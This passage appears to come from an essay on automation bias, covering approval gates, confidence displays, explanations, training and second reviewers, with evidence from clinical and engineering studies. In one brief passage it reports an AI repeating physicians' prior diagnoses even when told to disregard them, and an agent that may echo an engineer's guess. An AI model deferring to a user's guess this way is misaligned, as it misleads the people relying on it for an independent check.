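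Now suppose the bad outcome is losing a database that would take 20 hours to restore. With the same chances, requiring approval would prevent an hour of downtime on average for the same 15-minute wait. The urgency of an outage is therefore a good reason to let engineers restart a server without approval, but not to let them delete data. These numbers are invented, but an engineering team could replace them with its own.

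Companies have drawn such lines in different places. Amazon requires a colleague's review for access to live systems, Claude Code now relies mainly on an automatic check, and the software company that He and colleagues studied lets some changes through after only an AI review. Nobody has compared these arrangements in similar teams, so the companies' choices don't show that any of them works.

A team can test a block before imposing it. Penda ran AI Consult silently for half of its clinicians, and Brigham and Women's usually runs new alerts silently for a few weeks before clinicians see them. Engineers could similarly spend a month logging the actions a proposed block would have stopped, while letting those actions proceed. They would then review a sample to estimate how many were dangerous, and find out how long approval would have taken. The team could turn the block on if most of the actions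 were dangerous, or keep only the log if most were harmless. If the block is turned on, the on-call engineer could override it during an outage by giving a reason, which a colleague would read the next day.

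## Confidence displays and explanations

Pop-ups and blocks usually treat all recommendations of one kind alike, although only some are wrong. If a system also displayed how likely each recommendation was to be right, people could spend their time checking the doubtful ones. The displayed confidence would have to be calibrated, as a good risk score is. It would also have to discriminate, which means it would generally be higher for right recommendations than for wrong ones.

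### Why calibration is not enough

Suppose three systems each make 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. They differ only in the confidence they display.

| System | Displayed confidence | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 90% on all 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Informative | 95% on 80 | 76 | 4 |
| | 70% on 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Overconfident | 99% on 80 | 76 | 4 |
| | 95% on 20 | 14 | 6 |

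The flat system is perfectly calibrated, because 90% of the recommendations marked 90% are right. But its figures don't help anyone choose what to check. An engineer with time to check 20 recommendations would have to pick at random and would find two of the ten errors on average. With the informative system, the same engineer could check the 20 marked 70% and find six.

Researchers can measure discrimination with the AUC, as they do for sepsis models, by comparing right and wrong recommendations instead of patients with and without sepsis. The flat system has an AUC of 0.5 because ties count as half, and the other two systems both have 0.72. The AUC depends only on the order of the confidence figures, so researchers can't tell from it that the overconfident system's figures are too high.

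Overconfident figures are harmful when people use them to decide whether to check a recommendation. Suppose a check takes 10 minutes and always finds any error, and an undetected error wastes 90 minutes. Checking then saves time on average when the chance of an error is above about 11%. An engineer using the informative system would check the 20 doubtful recommendations, which would take 200 minutes and prevent the loss of 540. An engineer who believed the overconfident system would check none of them, because its figures never imply more than a 5% chance of an error.

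Even the informative system has four errors among the recommendations marked 95%, and people who check only the doubtful ones will miss all four. Checking only the doubtful ones is still better than checking 20 at random, as an engineer might have done before. It could be worse in work where errors are so serious that people used to check everything.

### Pharmacists and a display of uncertainty

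Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, had 30 US pharmacists check on screen whether bottles contained the right pills by comparing a photograph of each filled bottle with a reference picture. Each pharmacist judged 100 bottles without AI and 100 with it. For 15 of them, the AI showed only whether the pills matched in imprint, colour, shape and score line. The other 15 also saw a histogram of 50 repeated predictions, which formed a tall green peak when the AI was confident and spread out when it was not.

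The AI identified about 98% of pills correctly in ordinary use, but the researchers chose cases where it made many more mistakes. The table shows the share of bottles that the pharmacists judged correctly.

| The AI's advice | Bottles per pharmacist | No AI | AI without histogram | AI with histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right: reject the wrong pills | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Right: accept the correct pills | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
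| Wrong: accept the wrong pills | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Wrong: reject the correct pills | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

The figures without AI come from a different set of bottles, so there is one figure for all the wrong pills and one for all the correct pills.

Lester and colleagues conclude that the histogram protected pharmacists from following advice to dispense the wrong pills. The evidence for this is weak, because each pharmacist saw only two such bottles. The 83.3% and 76.7% are 25 and 23 correct decisions out of 30. The evidence on wrong advice to reject correct pills is stronger, with 240 decisions in each group, and it also favours the histogram.

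Across all 100 bottles, however, the pharmacists with the histogram were right slightly less often (93.1% compared with 94.2%). They rejected more correctly filled bottles, even when the AI rightly recommended accepting them. These needless rejections would matter more in a real pharmacy, where nearly all bottles contain the correct pills. If 20 of every 1,000 bottles were filled incorrectly and the AI's advice was always right, the rates in the table would mean about 50 more needless rejections and roughly one more error caught. That may be worthwhile if a second look takes only seconds, since the wrong drug can do serious harm.

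*Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* used webcams to track the same pharmacists' eyes. Those with the histogram looked at the photograph of the filled bottle for a median of 0.92 seconds, compared with 0.80 seconds for those with the plain AI. The extra looking occurred mainly when the advice was wrong, so a display of uncertainty can prompt people to recheck the evidence, as intended. The group with the histogram also decided faster, possibly because its members were seven years younger on average.

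### Radiographers and a percentage

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, studied two forms of AI feedback on X-rays of the arm and hand. The 94 participants, 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers, decided whether each examination showed a problem such as a fracture. They answered first on their own, then after seeing a heat map colouring the parts of the image that most influenced the AI, and finally after seeing the AI's diagnosis with a percentage confidence. The AI had performed well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the experiment.

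| Participants' accuracy | Alone | After the heat map | After the diagnosis and percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, students | 44.3% | 40.8% | 57.3% |
| AI right, radiographers | 50.5% | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| AI wrong, students | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| AI wrong, radiographers | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% |

The diagnosis improved accuracy when it was right, but when it was wrong, both groups were less accurate than they had been alone, and the students' accuracy fell about twice as much as the radiographers'. The heat map alone helped little. On examinations that showed a problem, average accuracy fell from about 66% to 58% after the heat map, then rose to 72% after the diagnosis.

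A confidence percentage could have limited the harm if it had been low for the wrong diagnoses. In the four examples Rainey and colleagues print, the two right diagnoses had confidences of 83.6% and 97.0%, and the two wrong ones had 65.2% and 99.3%. Four examples are too few to judge how well the percentages separated right diagnoses from wrong ones, but anyone who used the percentages to decide what to check would have skipped the mistake marked 99.3%.

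The experiment can't isolate the effect of the percentage, because nobody saw the diagnosis without it. About 43% of the participants viewed the X-rays on a phone, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence of how radiographers perform at work.

### How much clinicians respond to displayed confidence

In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI, each with at least 30 participants, and found only two that tested the effect of displaying the AI's certainty. In one, the display improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when it showed high certainty. The four errors that the informative system marks 95% carry the same risk.

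In a separate experiment on chest X-rays, researchers showed 220 US physicians advice with a confidence figure chosen at random between 65% and 94%. Three-quarters of the advice was right, so the figures were roughly correct on average, but like those of the flat system, they were useless for finding the errors. The figure had no detectable effect on the physicians' confidence in their own diagnoses. Ignoring it was sensible in this case, but physicians who learn to do so may also ignore figures that could help them find errors.

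Clinicians diagnosing melanoma, a skin cancer, responded only slightly to seeing how certain an AI was. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, their average confidence score was 7.82 when the AI was confident and 7.69 when it was uncertain, a gap of 0.13 points. The gap was 0.07 points before they could see the AI's certainty.

People may find it hard to tell which advice to doubt when an aid doesn't show how certain it is. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* tested a diagnostic aid with no such display. Clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the aid was right and 40.0% when it was wrong, and their confidence did not vary with the aid's accuracy. The developers plan to add certainty cues.

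Asking clinicians to judge for themselves how far to trust the advice does not seem to solve the problem either. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, ten Japanese physicians who did this judged correctly in 61.5% of cases. They diagnosed 41.5% of cases correctly, compared with 46% for ten physicians who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

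### Do explanations expose wrong advice?

An explanation might help where a confidence figure fails. If an AI diagnosed pneumonia because of a label in the corner of the X-ray, a doctor who could see that would know to reject the diagnosis.

A randomised trial tested this idea with 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states between April 2022 and January 2023. The participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They reviewed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, each with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each case, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease) was the cause.

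Each clinician judged two cases without AI, three with a standard model's predictions, and three with predictions that the researchers had deliberately biased to contain systematic errors. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the 457 clinicians to also see image-based explanations of the predictions. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change from that level in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

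| Predictions | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (+0.5 to +5.2) | +4.4 (+2.0 to +6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The explanations recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to biased predictions, and even that could be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. So the explanations may have undone more than half of the harm, but they are very unlikely to have undone all of it.

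If *p* is the share of cases with biased predictions, the AI without explanations does more harm than good when

11.3 × *p* > 2.9 × (1 − *p*)

which is true when *p* is above about 20%. With explanations, the threshold is about 33%. Much of that increase comes from the explanations' apparent benefit when the predictions were sound, and the difference between the thresholds is as uncertain as the figures behind it.

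Supporters of explanations can reply that these heat maps were crude and that the clinicians were not trained to read them. A heat map shows which part of the image influenced the model's output, but not what the model inferred from it. Pneumonia and heart failure can both cloud the same part of a lung, so highlighting that area is consistent with either diagnosis. The map would expose an error only if the model had relied on something plainly irrelevant.

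The experiment with 220 physicians used much better explanations, which radiologists prepared to imitate those of an excellent AI system. Some physicians saw boxes around the abnormal areas of the X-ray, and others saw a typical image of the disease for comparison. When the advice was right, physicians were accurate 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with comparison images. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 23.6% and 26.1%.

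Everyone in that experiment saw some kind of explanation, so it can't show whether either kind was better than none. But when the advice was wrong, about three-quarters of the diagnoses were too, even though experts had prepared the explanations. The boxes also made physicians quicker to adopt the advice, whether or not it was right.

Other experiments give mixed results. Of the 13 studies of performance that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, five found that explanations improved it, six found no effect and two found that they made it worse. In three studies, explanations did more harm than good when the AI was wrong, because they persuaded clinicians to accept the error. But in two others, explanations of wrong recommendations rightly lowered clinicians' trust in the AI. These counts ignore the size and quality of the studies, so they mainly show that the effect of explanations varies.

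*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* summarises an experiment that separated the effect of an AI's explanation from that of its prediction. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, and seeing the AI's prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a heat map raised it to 88.5%, but that further increase was not statistically significant. In the melanoma study, explanations raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12%, which is welcome only if confidence rises less when the diagnosis is wrong.

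An explanation of one step in an AI's reasoning may expose errors in that step but not in others. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports interviews with radiologists about three kinds of explanation for an AI that judged how far a cancer had spread. One kind helped them check whether the AI had identified individual tumours correctly, but not how it had used those tumours to determine the cancer's stage. The radiologists most trusted the kind closest to their own clinical reasoning. The interviews can't show which explanation led to better decisions, and a familiar line of reasoning can still lead to a wrong conclusion.

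Better explanations do seem to help clinicians use good advice. There is much less evidence that they help clinicians reject bad advice.

### What the FDA expects clinicians to review

In the US, decision support software is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions, the last of which concerns explanations. The FDA interprets these conditions in its January 2026 guidance. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work with ordinary medical information, and it must support a clinician's judgement without replacing it. It must also let the clinician independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that the clinician does not rely primarily on the software.

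The respiratory failure trial does not test this policy directly. Its AI analysed chest X-rays, so a commercial version would count as a medical device whatever explanation came with it. The FDA also asks for more than a heat map. It recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software works, what data they used and how well it performed in clinical studies. The software should also flag relevant unknowns for each patient, such as missing or corrupted data.

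The last of these recommendations is probably the most useful when a doctor is making a decision. A note that the latest potassium result is three days old gives the doctor a specific fact to check. A validation summary may help a hospital decide whether to buy the software, but it can't show a doctor whether today's recommendation is wrong.

The condition concerns what the developer intends the software to make possible, so a product could meet it even if clinicians seldom reviewed anything. The guidance says developers may sometimes need to test whether their design works for users. In the prescribing experiment with medical students, almost half of those who read the drug reference entry contradicting a false alert still followed the alert, which shows why developers should do this testing.

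Advice on critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet this condition, partly because people rely more on automation when they are in a hurry. But the FDA has not specified which decisions count as time-critical, as the law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA proposes to judge risk by how much the software directs the user or acts by itself, and by what could happen if someone relied on a wrong output. This approach fits the trial evidence better because including an explanation would not by itself make a product count as less risky. The FDA requested comments by 19 October,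 and the proposal is not yet policy.

### Highlighting doubtful code

One form of confidence display for programmers can point to an exact place in the advice. A language model writes code in tokens, short pieces such as a word or a symbol, and calculates a probability for each one. A programming tool can highlight the tokens with the lowest probabilities, much as a word processor underlines possible spelling mistakes.

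A low probability often means only that there were several good options. If a model could equally well give a variable any of ten names, each name has a probability of 10%, even though all ten would work. The model may also give a high probability to a common piece of code that is wrong for this program. The probability measures how likely the model is to write something, so it doesn't reliably show the programmer what needs changing.

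*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared highlighting low-probability tokens with highlighting the tokens programmers were most likely to edit. Thirty programmers at a large technology company each completed three short tasks, starting from AI-written code that contained mistakes. They had no highlights for one task, low-probability highlights for another and predicted-edit highlights for a third. The two methods highlighted about the same amount of text.

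| | No highlights | Low probability | Predicted edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, with a 10-minute limit | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted tokens that programmers changed | – | 26% | 65% |
| Characters that programmers added | 149 | 122 | 92 |

Low-probability highlights were not measurably better than no highlights. They often marked correct code, such as the word that begins a function, and missed obvious mistakes, such as a function with the wrong name. Programmers finished significantly faster with predicted-edit highlights than with low-probability ones. Their code also passed more tests, but with 30 people that difference could be due to chance.

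The predicted edits were unrealistically good. The researchers had asked nine other programmers to repair the same code and highlighted whatever at least four out of six changed, so the highlights were close to an answer key. A real tool would have to predict edits to code that nobody had repaired yet, perhaps by learning from records of how programmers changed earlier suggestions.

All the code in the experiment contained mistakes, so the results can't show how highlights affect correct code. Highlights might lead programmers to change code that was already right, much as the histogram led pharmacists to reject more bottles that were filled correctly. The code came from Codex, a long-outdated OpenAI model. But newer models still choose among equally good names, so low-probability highlights probably have the same weakness.

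### Stated confidence and assured wording

Agents usually express confidence in words or as a percentage for the whole answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues summarise early research on such statements. Training a model to express uncertainty improved its calibration, but a separate model trained to estimate confidence was often better calibrated than the language model's own statements. Those results are several years old and a poor guide to how well today's models are calibrated on technical questions.

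An engineering team can check its own agent's calibration by grouping past recommendations by stated confidence and counting how many in each group were right. The check needs a fair number of cases because chance affects the counts. An agent that is right 90% of the time will usually get anywhere from 84 to 96 answers right out of 100. Pooling cases from many teams would provide enough sooner, but a good overall result could hide poor calibration on one team's systems.

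The team should also agree on what counts as a correct diagnosis. A diagnosis may name the right failing service but the wrong cause, so the same answer could warrant 95% confidence about the service and 50% about the cause.

The wording of advice can influence people even without a stated confidence level. Jackson and colleagues describe a study in which clinicians agreed with an AI more often when it told them what to do than when it presented the same kind of information neutrally. In another study, more assertive advice improved some of the clinicians' attitudes towards the AI. Neither result shows that the wording improved their decisions.

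Engineers are probably susceptible to this effect too. "Restart the payment service" sounds more certain than "the logs are consistent with a stuck payment service", although the evidence may be identical. If an agent writes every diagnosis in the same confident tone, or hedges every sentence, the tone doesn't help engineers choose what to check, just as a confidence figure of 90% on every recommendation wouldn't. The wording helps only if it is more doubtful when the agent is more likely to be wrong.

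### Evidence an engineer can rerun

Unlike a heat map shown to a doctor, an agent's report can sometimes include a prediction that the engineer can test, which is better than an explanation. Suppose an agent reports that a recent change broke the login page and attaches a failing test. The engineer can undo the change on a copy of the system and run the test again. If it still fails, the engineer has good reason to doubt the diagnosis.

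A log line is weaker evidence because a real error message may be a result of the outage or unrelated to it, though the engineer can look it up to confirm that the agent did not invent it. A source's date is weaker still. It might have made the Amazon engineer suspicious of advice from an outdated wiki, but a page of any age can be right or wrong.

A test, a heat map and a drug reference can all make advice easier to check, but a test needs less interpretation than the other two. Rerunnable evidence could therefore plausibly help engineers reject wrong advice more than explanations have helped clinicians. The experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues offers only indirect support. The programmers could run tests at any time, so they could see that their code was failing even when they could not repair it in time. But they had the tests in all three conditions, so the experiment did not measure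 how much difference the tests made.

A direct experiment would give engineers both right and wrong diagnoses. Some would come with only a written explanation, and others would also include a command that reproduced the fault. Researchers would record how often engineers followed the wrong diagnoses and whether they ran the command, because a command that engineers don't run may only make the advice look more trustworthy.

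The quality of the tests also matters. One task in the highlighting experiment was to convert a number to base 7, and the AI's code added an extra zero to every answer. If a programmer deleted the zero, the program would pass all the tests but still give a wrong answer in one case they did not cover.

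## Training, independent judgement and second reviewers

Confidence displays and rerunnable tests change what comes with a recommendation. An organisation can also try to change how people handle recommendations. It can train people, hold them accountable, ask for their own answer before they see the advice, or have a second person check the decision.

### Physicians trained to use AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians got the model's own recommendations, while the other half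 got versions in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases.

Reviewers scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians averaged 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with the planted errors. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

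The errors affected only half the cases. If the two groups did equally well on the other half, the gap on the affected cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

Training therefore did not remove the effect of wrong advice. It may have reduced the effect, but the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison. It also had no group working without ChatGPT, so part of the gap may have arisen because one group received less correct advice, rather than because the errors misled them. For example, a physician who rejected a wrong recommendation and then failed to find the right diagnosis alone would have lowered the group's average without showing any automation bias.

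A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained errors in three of the cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating shown with a traffic light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group that saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the training had left room for improvement.

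The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so either could have produced the benefit. The researchers also planted the errors themselves, and other models may detect planted errors more easily than mistakes that language models tend to share.

### Warnings, practice failures and accountability

A general warning doesn't seem to be enough. The medical students in the prescribing experiment knew they should check every alert, yet they followed most of the false ones. Teaching people about automation bias may work better. *Check the box!* summarises a flight simulation in which some participants learned about the bias and were encouraged to verify the automation. They did better than both a control group and people who were only prompted to verify.

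Another approach is to let people see the system fail during training. In several simulations of industrial process control, participants who had seen the system fail relied on it less afterwards. This is only a partial success, because someone who has learned to distrust a system may also reject its good advice.

The medical evidence on experiencing failures is less encouraging. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* describes an experiment that varied the order in which physicians saw correct and incorrect suggested diagnoses. The order did not affect whether they accepted later suggestions. The nurses and physicians tested by Choudhury and colleagues got feedback after every case and still accepted half of the wrong recommendations. Training might help more if it taught people which kinds of mistakes to look for.

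Accountability has also had mixed results. It reduced automation bias in one flight simulation, but in the hiring experiment described in *Check the box!*, reminding people of their responsibility had little effect.

In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) tested several versions of the idea on 96 physicians in groups of 24. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases alone, then saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could change any answer that differed from the AI's.

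| What the physicians were told | Final diagnoses that were right |
|---|---|
| Nothing about responsibility | 59.2% |
| They were fully responsible | 59.6% |
| They shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers | 49.6% |
| A responsibility cue appeared when they disagreed with the AI | 71.7% |

Full responsibility made no detectable difference. The physicians were less accurate with shared responsibility, but the drop could have been chance. The cue at the moment of disagreement raised accuracy by 12.5 points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7).

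The groups started with similar accuracy. Physicians who shared responsibility and those who saw the cue also changed their answers about equally often, so the cue group must have made better changes. Perhaps the cue led them to re-examine the case instead of simply giving way. But a gain of 12.5 points from a few words on a screen is surprisingly large, and the experiment was small. Liu and Wu also warn that people could tire of the cue.

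Reminding engineers after an incident that they are responsible for whatever they run is therefore unlikely to bring much improvement. A prompt that appears only when the engineer and the agent disagree looks more promising, but it requires the engineer to form an opinion first.

### Answering before seeing the advice

The intensive care doctors and dermatologists who answered before seeing any advice followed less of the wrong advice than the students and nurses did, but they also rejected more of the right advice. They were also more expert, so a fair test of answering first needs similar people in each condition.

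*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with 70 US physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. Some physicians saw the AI's analysis of a written case before giving their own. Others gave theirs first, then saw the AI's and could revise their answers. In both groups, the system could also summarise where the physician and the AI agreed and disagreed.

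Physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first and 82% when they answered first, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). Physicians who answered first also took longer, averaging 688 seconds per case compared with 631. The difference rose to 92 seconds after the researchers excluded physicians who had not followed the instructions.

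These figures measure the drawback of answering first but not its main benefit. The researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone scored about as well as the physicians using it, so most of its advice was worth following. Answering first would look better in a trial with more wrong advice.

Answering before seeing the AI's analysis would still not give complete protection. After physicians in the second group saw the analysis, their scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases but fell in 12. The students reading X-rays in Rainey and colleagues' experiment also answered first, and wrong diagnoses from the AI lowered their accuracy by about ten points.

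Whether answering first helps depends on how often the advice is wrong. Suppose answering first makes an engineer 20 percentage points less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis and 10 points less likely to follow a right one. If both mistakes do equal harm, answering first helps when more than a third of the diagnoses are wrong. Meta's agent failed to give even a useful direction in 40% of the investigations that reviewers could score, so engineers there would benefit. Kuaishou's agent was right in 82% of emergencies, so answering first would help there only if following a wrong diagnosis did more than about 2.3 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

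The person's answer must also be hidden from the AI. In a sample of cases, Everett and colleagues found that the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases where it had seen them, but in only 3% where it had not. The AI sometimes followed the physician even when told to disregard the earlier answer. Likewise, if an engineer asks an agent "I think the database is overloaded, do you agree?", the agent may repeat the engineer's guess and add reasons for it.

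### Loss of skill in colonoscopy

All of these remedies depend on someone being able to recognise a wrong recommendation. If people lose that ability by working with AI, the remedies will become less effective just as the organisation comes to rely on them.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI can mark possible polyps on the screen during the examination. Doctors look especially for adenomas, which are polyps that can become cancer, and their performance is often measured by the share of examinations in which they find at least one.

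In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days and not others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

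The adenoma detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), from 28.4% of 795 patients before the change to 22.4% of 648 patients after it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

This was an observational study, and AI was not the only change. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the heavier workload could have given doctors less time or made them more tired. Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors would lose skill within three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

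Another reason for caution is that even with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had found before they had any AI. Loss of skill could explain this if the AI made up for only half of the loss, but so could a change in the patients or the workload.

A doctor who has lost the skill of recognising adenomas would need retraining, but one who has got into the habit of waiting for the AI's marks might recover quickly after a reminder to search. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when using AI, which fits a change of habit.

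A later trial in Norway found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period when they used AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
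| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment, neither group's odds of finding a polyp changed significantly between the first and last periods. For the experienced doctors, the later odds were 0.93 times the original (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 falls below that interval, so a loss that large looks unlikely in Norway, though a smaller one remains possible.

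The Norwegian trial also had weaknesses. The inexperienced doctors would probably have improved with practice anyway, which could have hidden some harm from the AI. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period. The experienced doctors did no better with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

Some research even suggests that training with AI has a lasting benefit. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better later performance among trainees who had learned with AI, but it covered only six doctors. Together, the colonoscopy studies make loss of skill a reasonable concern but do not establish it. The researchers who ran the Polish study describe it, in a published reply to letters, as a way to generate hypotheses.

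In one of those letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that when a tool does a task reliably, doctors may reasonably practise it less and give their attention to other tasks. This becomes dangerous when the tool fails or is unavailable. They recommend practising regularly with the AI switched off and measuring doctors' performance separately with and without it. Both would be sensible even if the Polish result turned out to be wrong, because a hospital that measures only performance with AI can't detect a loss of skill.

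### What programmers learn when AI helps

Researchers have mostly studied whether programmers learn new skills while using AI, not whether they lose old ones. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a trial under Anthropic's fellowship programme in which 52 developers were asked to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None had used Trio before. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, capable of writing the full solutions. All then took a quiz without AI.

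The developers with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points, and were not significantly faster. The largest gap was in debugging, the skill an engineer most needs to judge an agent's diagnosis. Developers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own, which probably taught them more.

Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. The 12 developers who relied on it to write or repair their code fell into three groups, with average scores from 24% to 39%. Another 12 asked about concepts or requested explanations, and their groups averaged 65% to 86%. The developers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations might have learned more anyway. The trial also lasted only about an hour and tested a chat assistant that is now old. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss in learning to be greater with agents, because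 people using them need to think less about what to ask.

Later research supports some of these concerns. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with AI scored 89% on a coding assessment, compared with 69% for those without it. But immediately afterwards, only 48% of the students with AI could accurately recall a line of their code, compared with 85% of the others. This is weaker evidence of lost skill than the quiz, because recalling a line is different from being able to debug a program.

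*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews experiments with mixed results. In trials with 1,222 participants, AI improved immediate performance but made later unassisted work worse, mainly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. In a supervised experiment with 211 people, access to an assistant raised unaided test scores, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gains came mainly from people who had used the assistant to explain concepts.

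Observational evidence also suggests that AI need not prevent people from becoming experts. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site and looked for signs of AI use, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Among recent entrants who reached a contest that bans AI, those whose practice had shifted most towards this pattern tended to do better. Yao's explanation is that qualifying for the contest screens out people who let AI replace their practice, so the result is weak evidence about the average user.

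Managers may not notice when an engineer's unaided skill is falling behind. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which people who had asked an AI for help did worse without it than their assisted results predicted. An engineer who resolves incidents quickly with an agent may therefore be less able to check the agent's work than their record suggests.

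### Adding a second reviewer

Medicine has long used second reviewers. In many breast screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram, and the second can do so without knowing what the first thought. Hospital pharmacists check doctors' prescriptions. They start from the doctor's order and often use the same patient record, but they have different training and so may notice different problems.

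Both checks can fail. In the experiment by Lester and colleagues, pharmacists working without AI missed almost a fifth of the wrongly filled bottles. In the Philadelphia trial, clinicians seldom gave up the risky drug combination when a pharmacist intervened, as was usual practice, so finding a problem does not ensure that anyone acts on it. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists with AI support found more cancers than the standard pairs of radiologists, so adding another person is not always the best choice.

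In code review, a colleague usually sees a finished change together with the author's description of it. If an agent wrote both, the reviewer begins with the agent's account of the problem. Senior approval has the same weakness. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times reported that after the outages at Amazon's shop, junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it has no such requirement. Such approval is less useful if the senior engineer would miss the same errors as the junior one.

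Suppose an agent gives 1,000 wrong diagnoses and each of two engineers, working alone, would miss 40% of the errors. The number that both miss is

1,000 × (share the first misses) × (share of those that the second also misses)

If their misses are independent, the second engineer also misses 40% of what the first missed, so 160 errors get past both.

Two engineers' misses are seldom independent, because some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose each engineer misses 10% of the easy half and 70% of the hard half, which still averages 40%. Both engineers would then miss the same 5 easy errors and 245 hard ones, 250 in total. The overlap could be much greater if both read the same persuasive explanation from the agent. The last row of the table assumes that, in that case, the second engineer misses 90% of what the first missed.

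| Situation | Errors the first engineer misses | Errors both miss | Errors the second engineer catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 400 | 160 | 240 |
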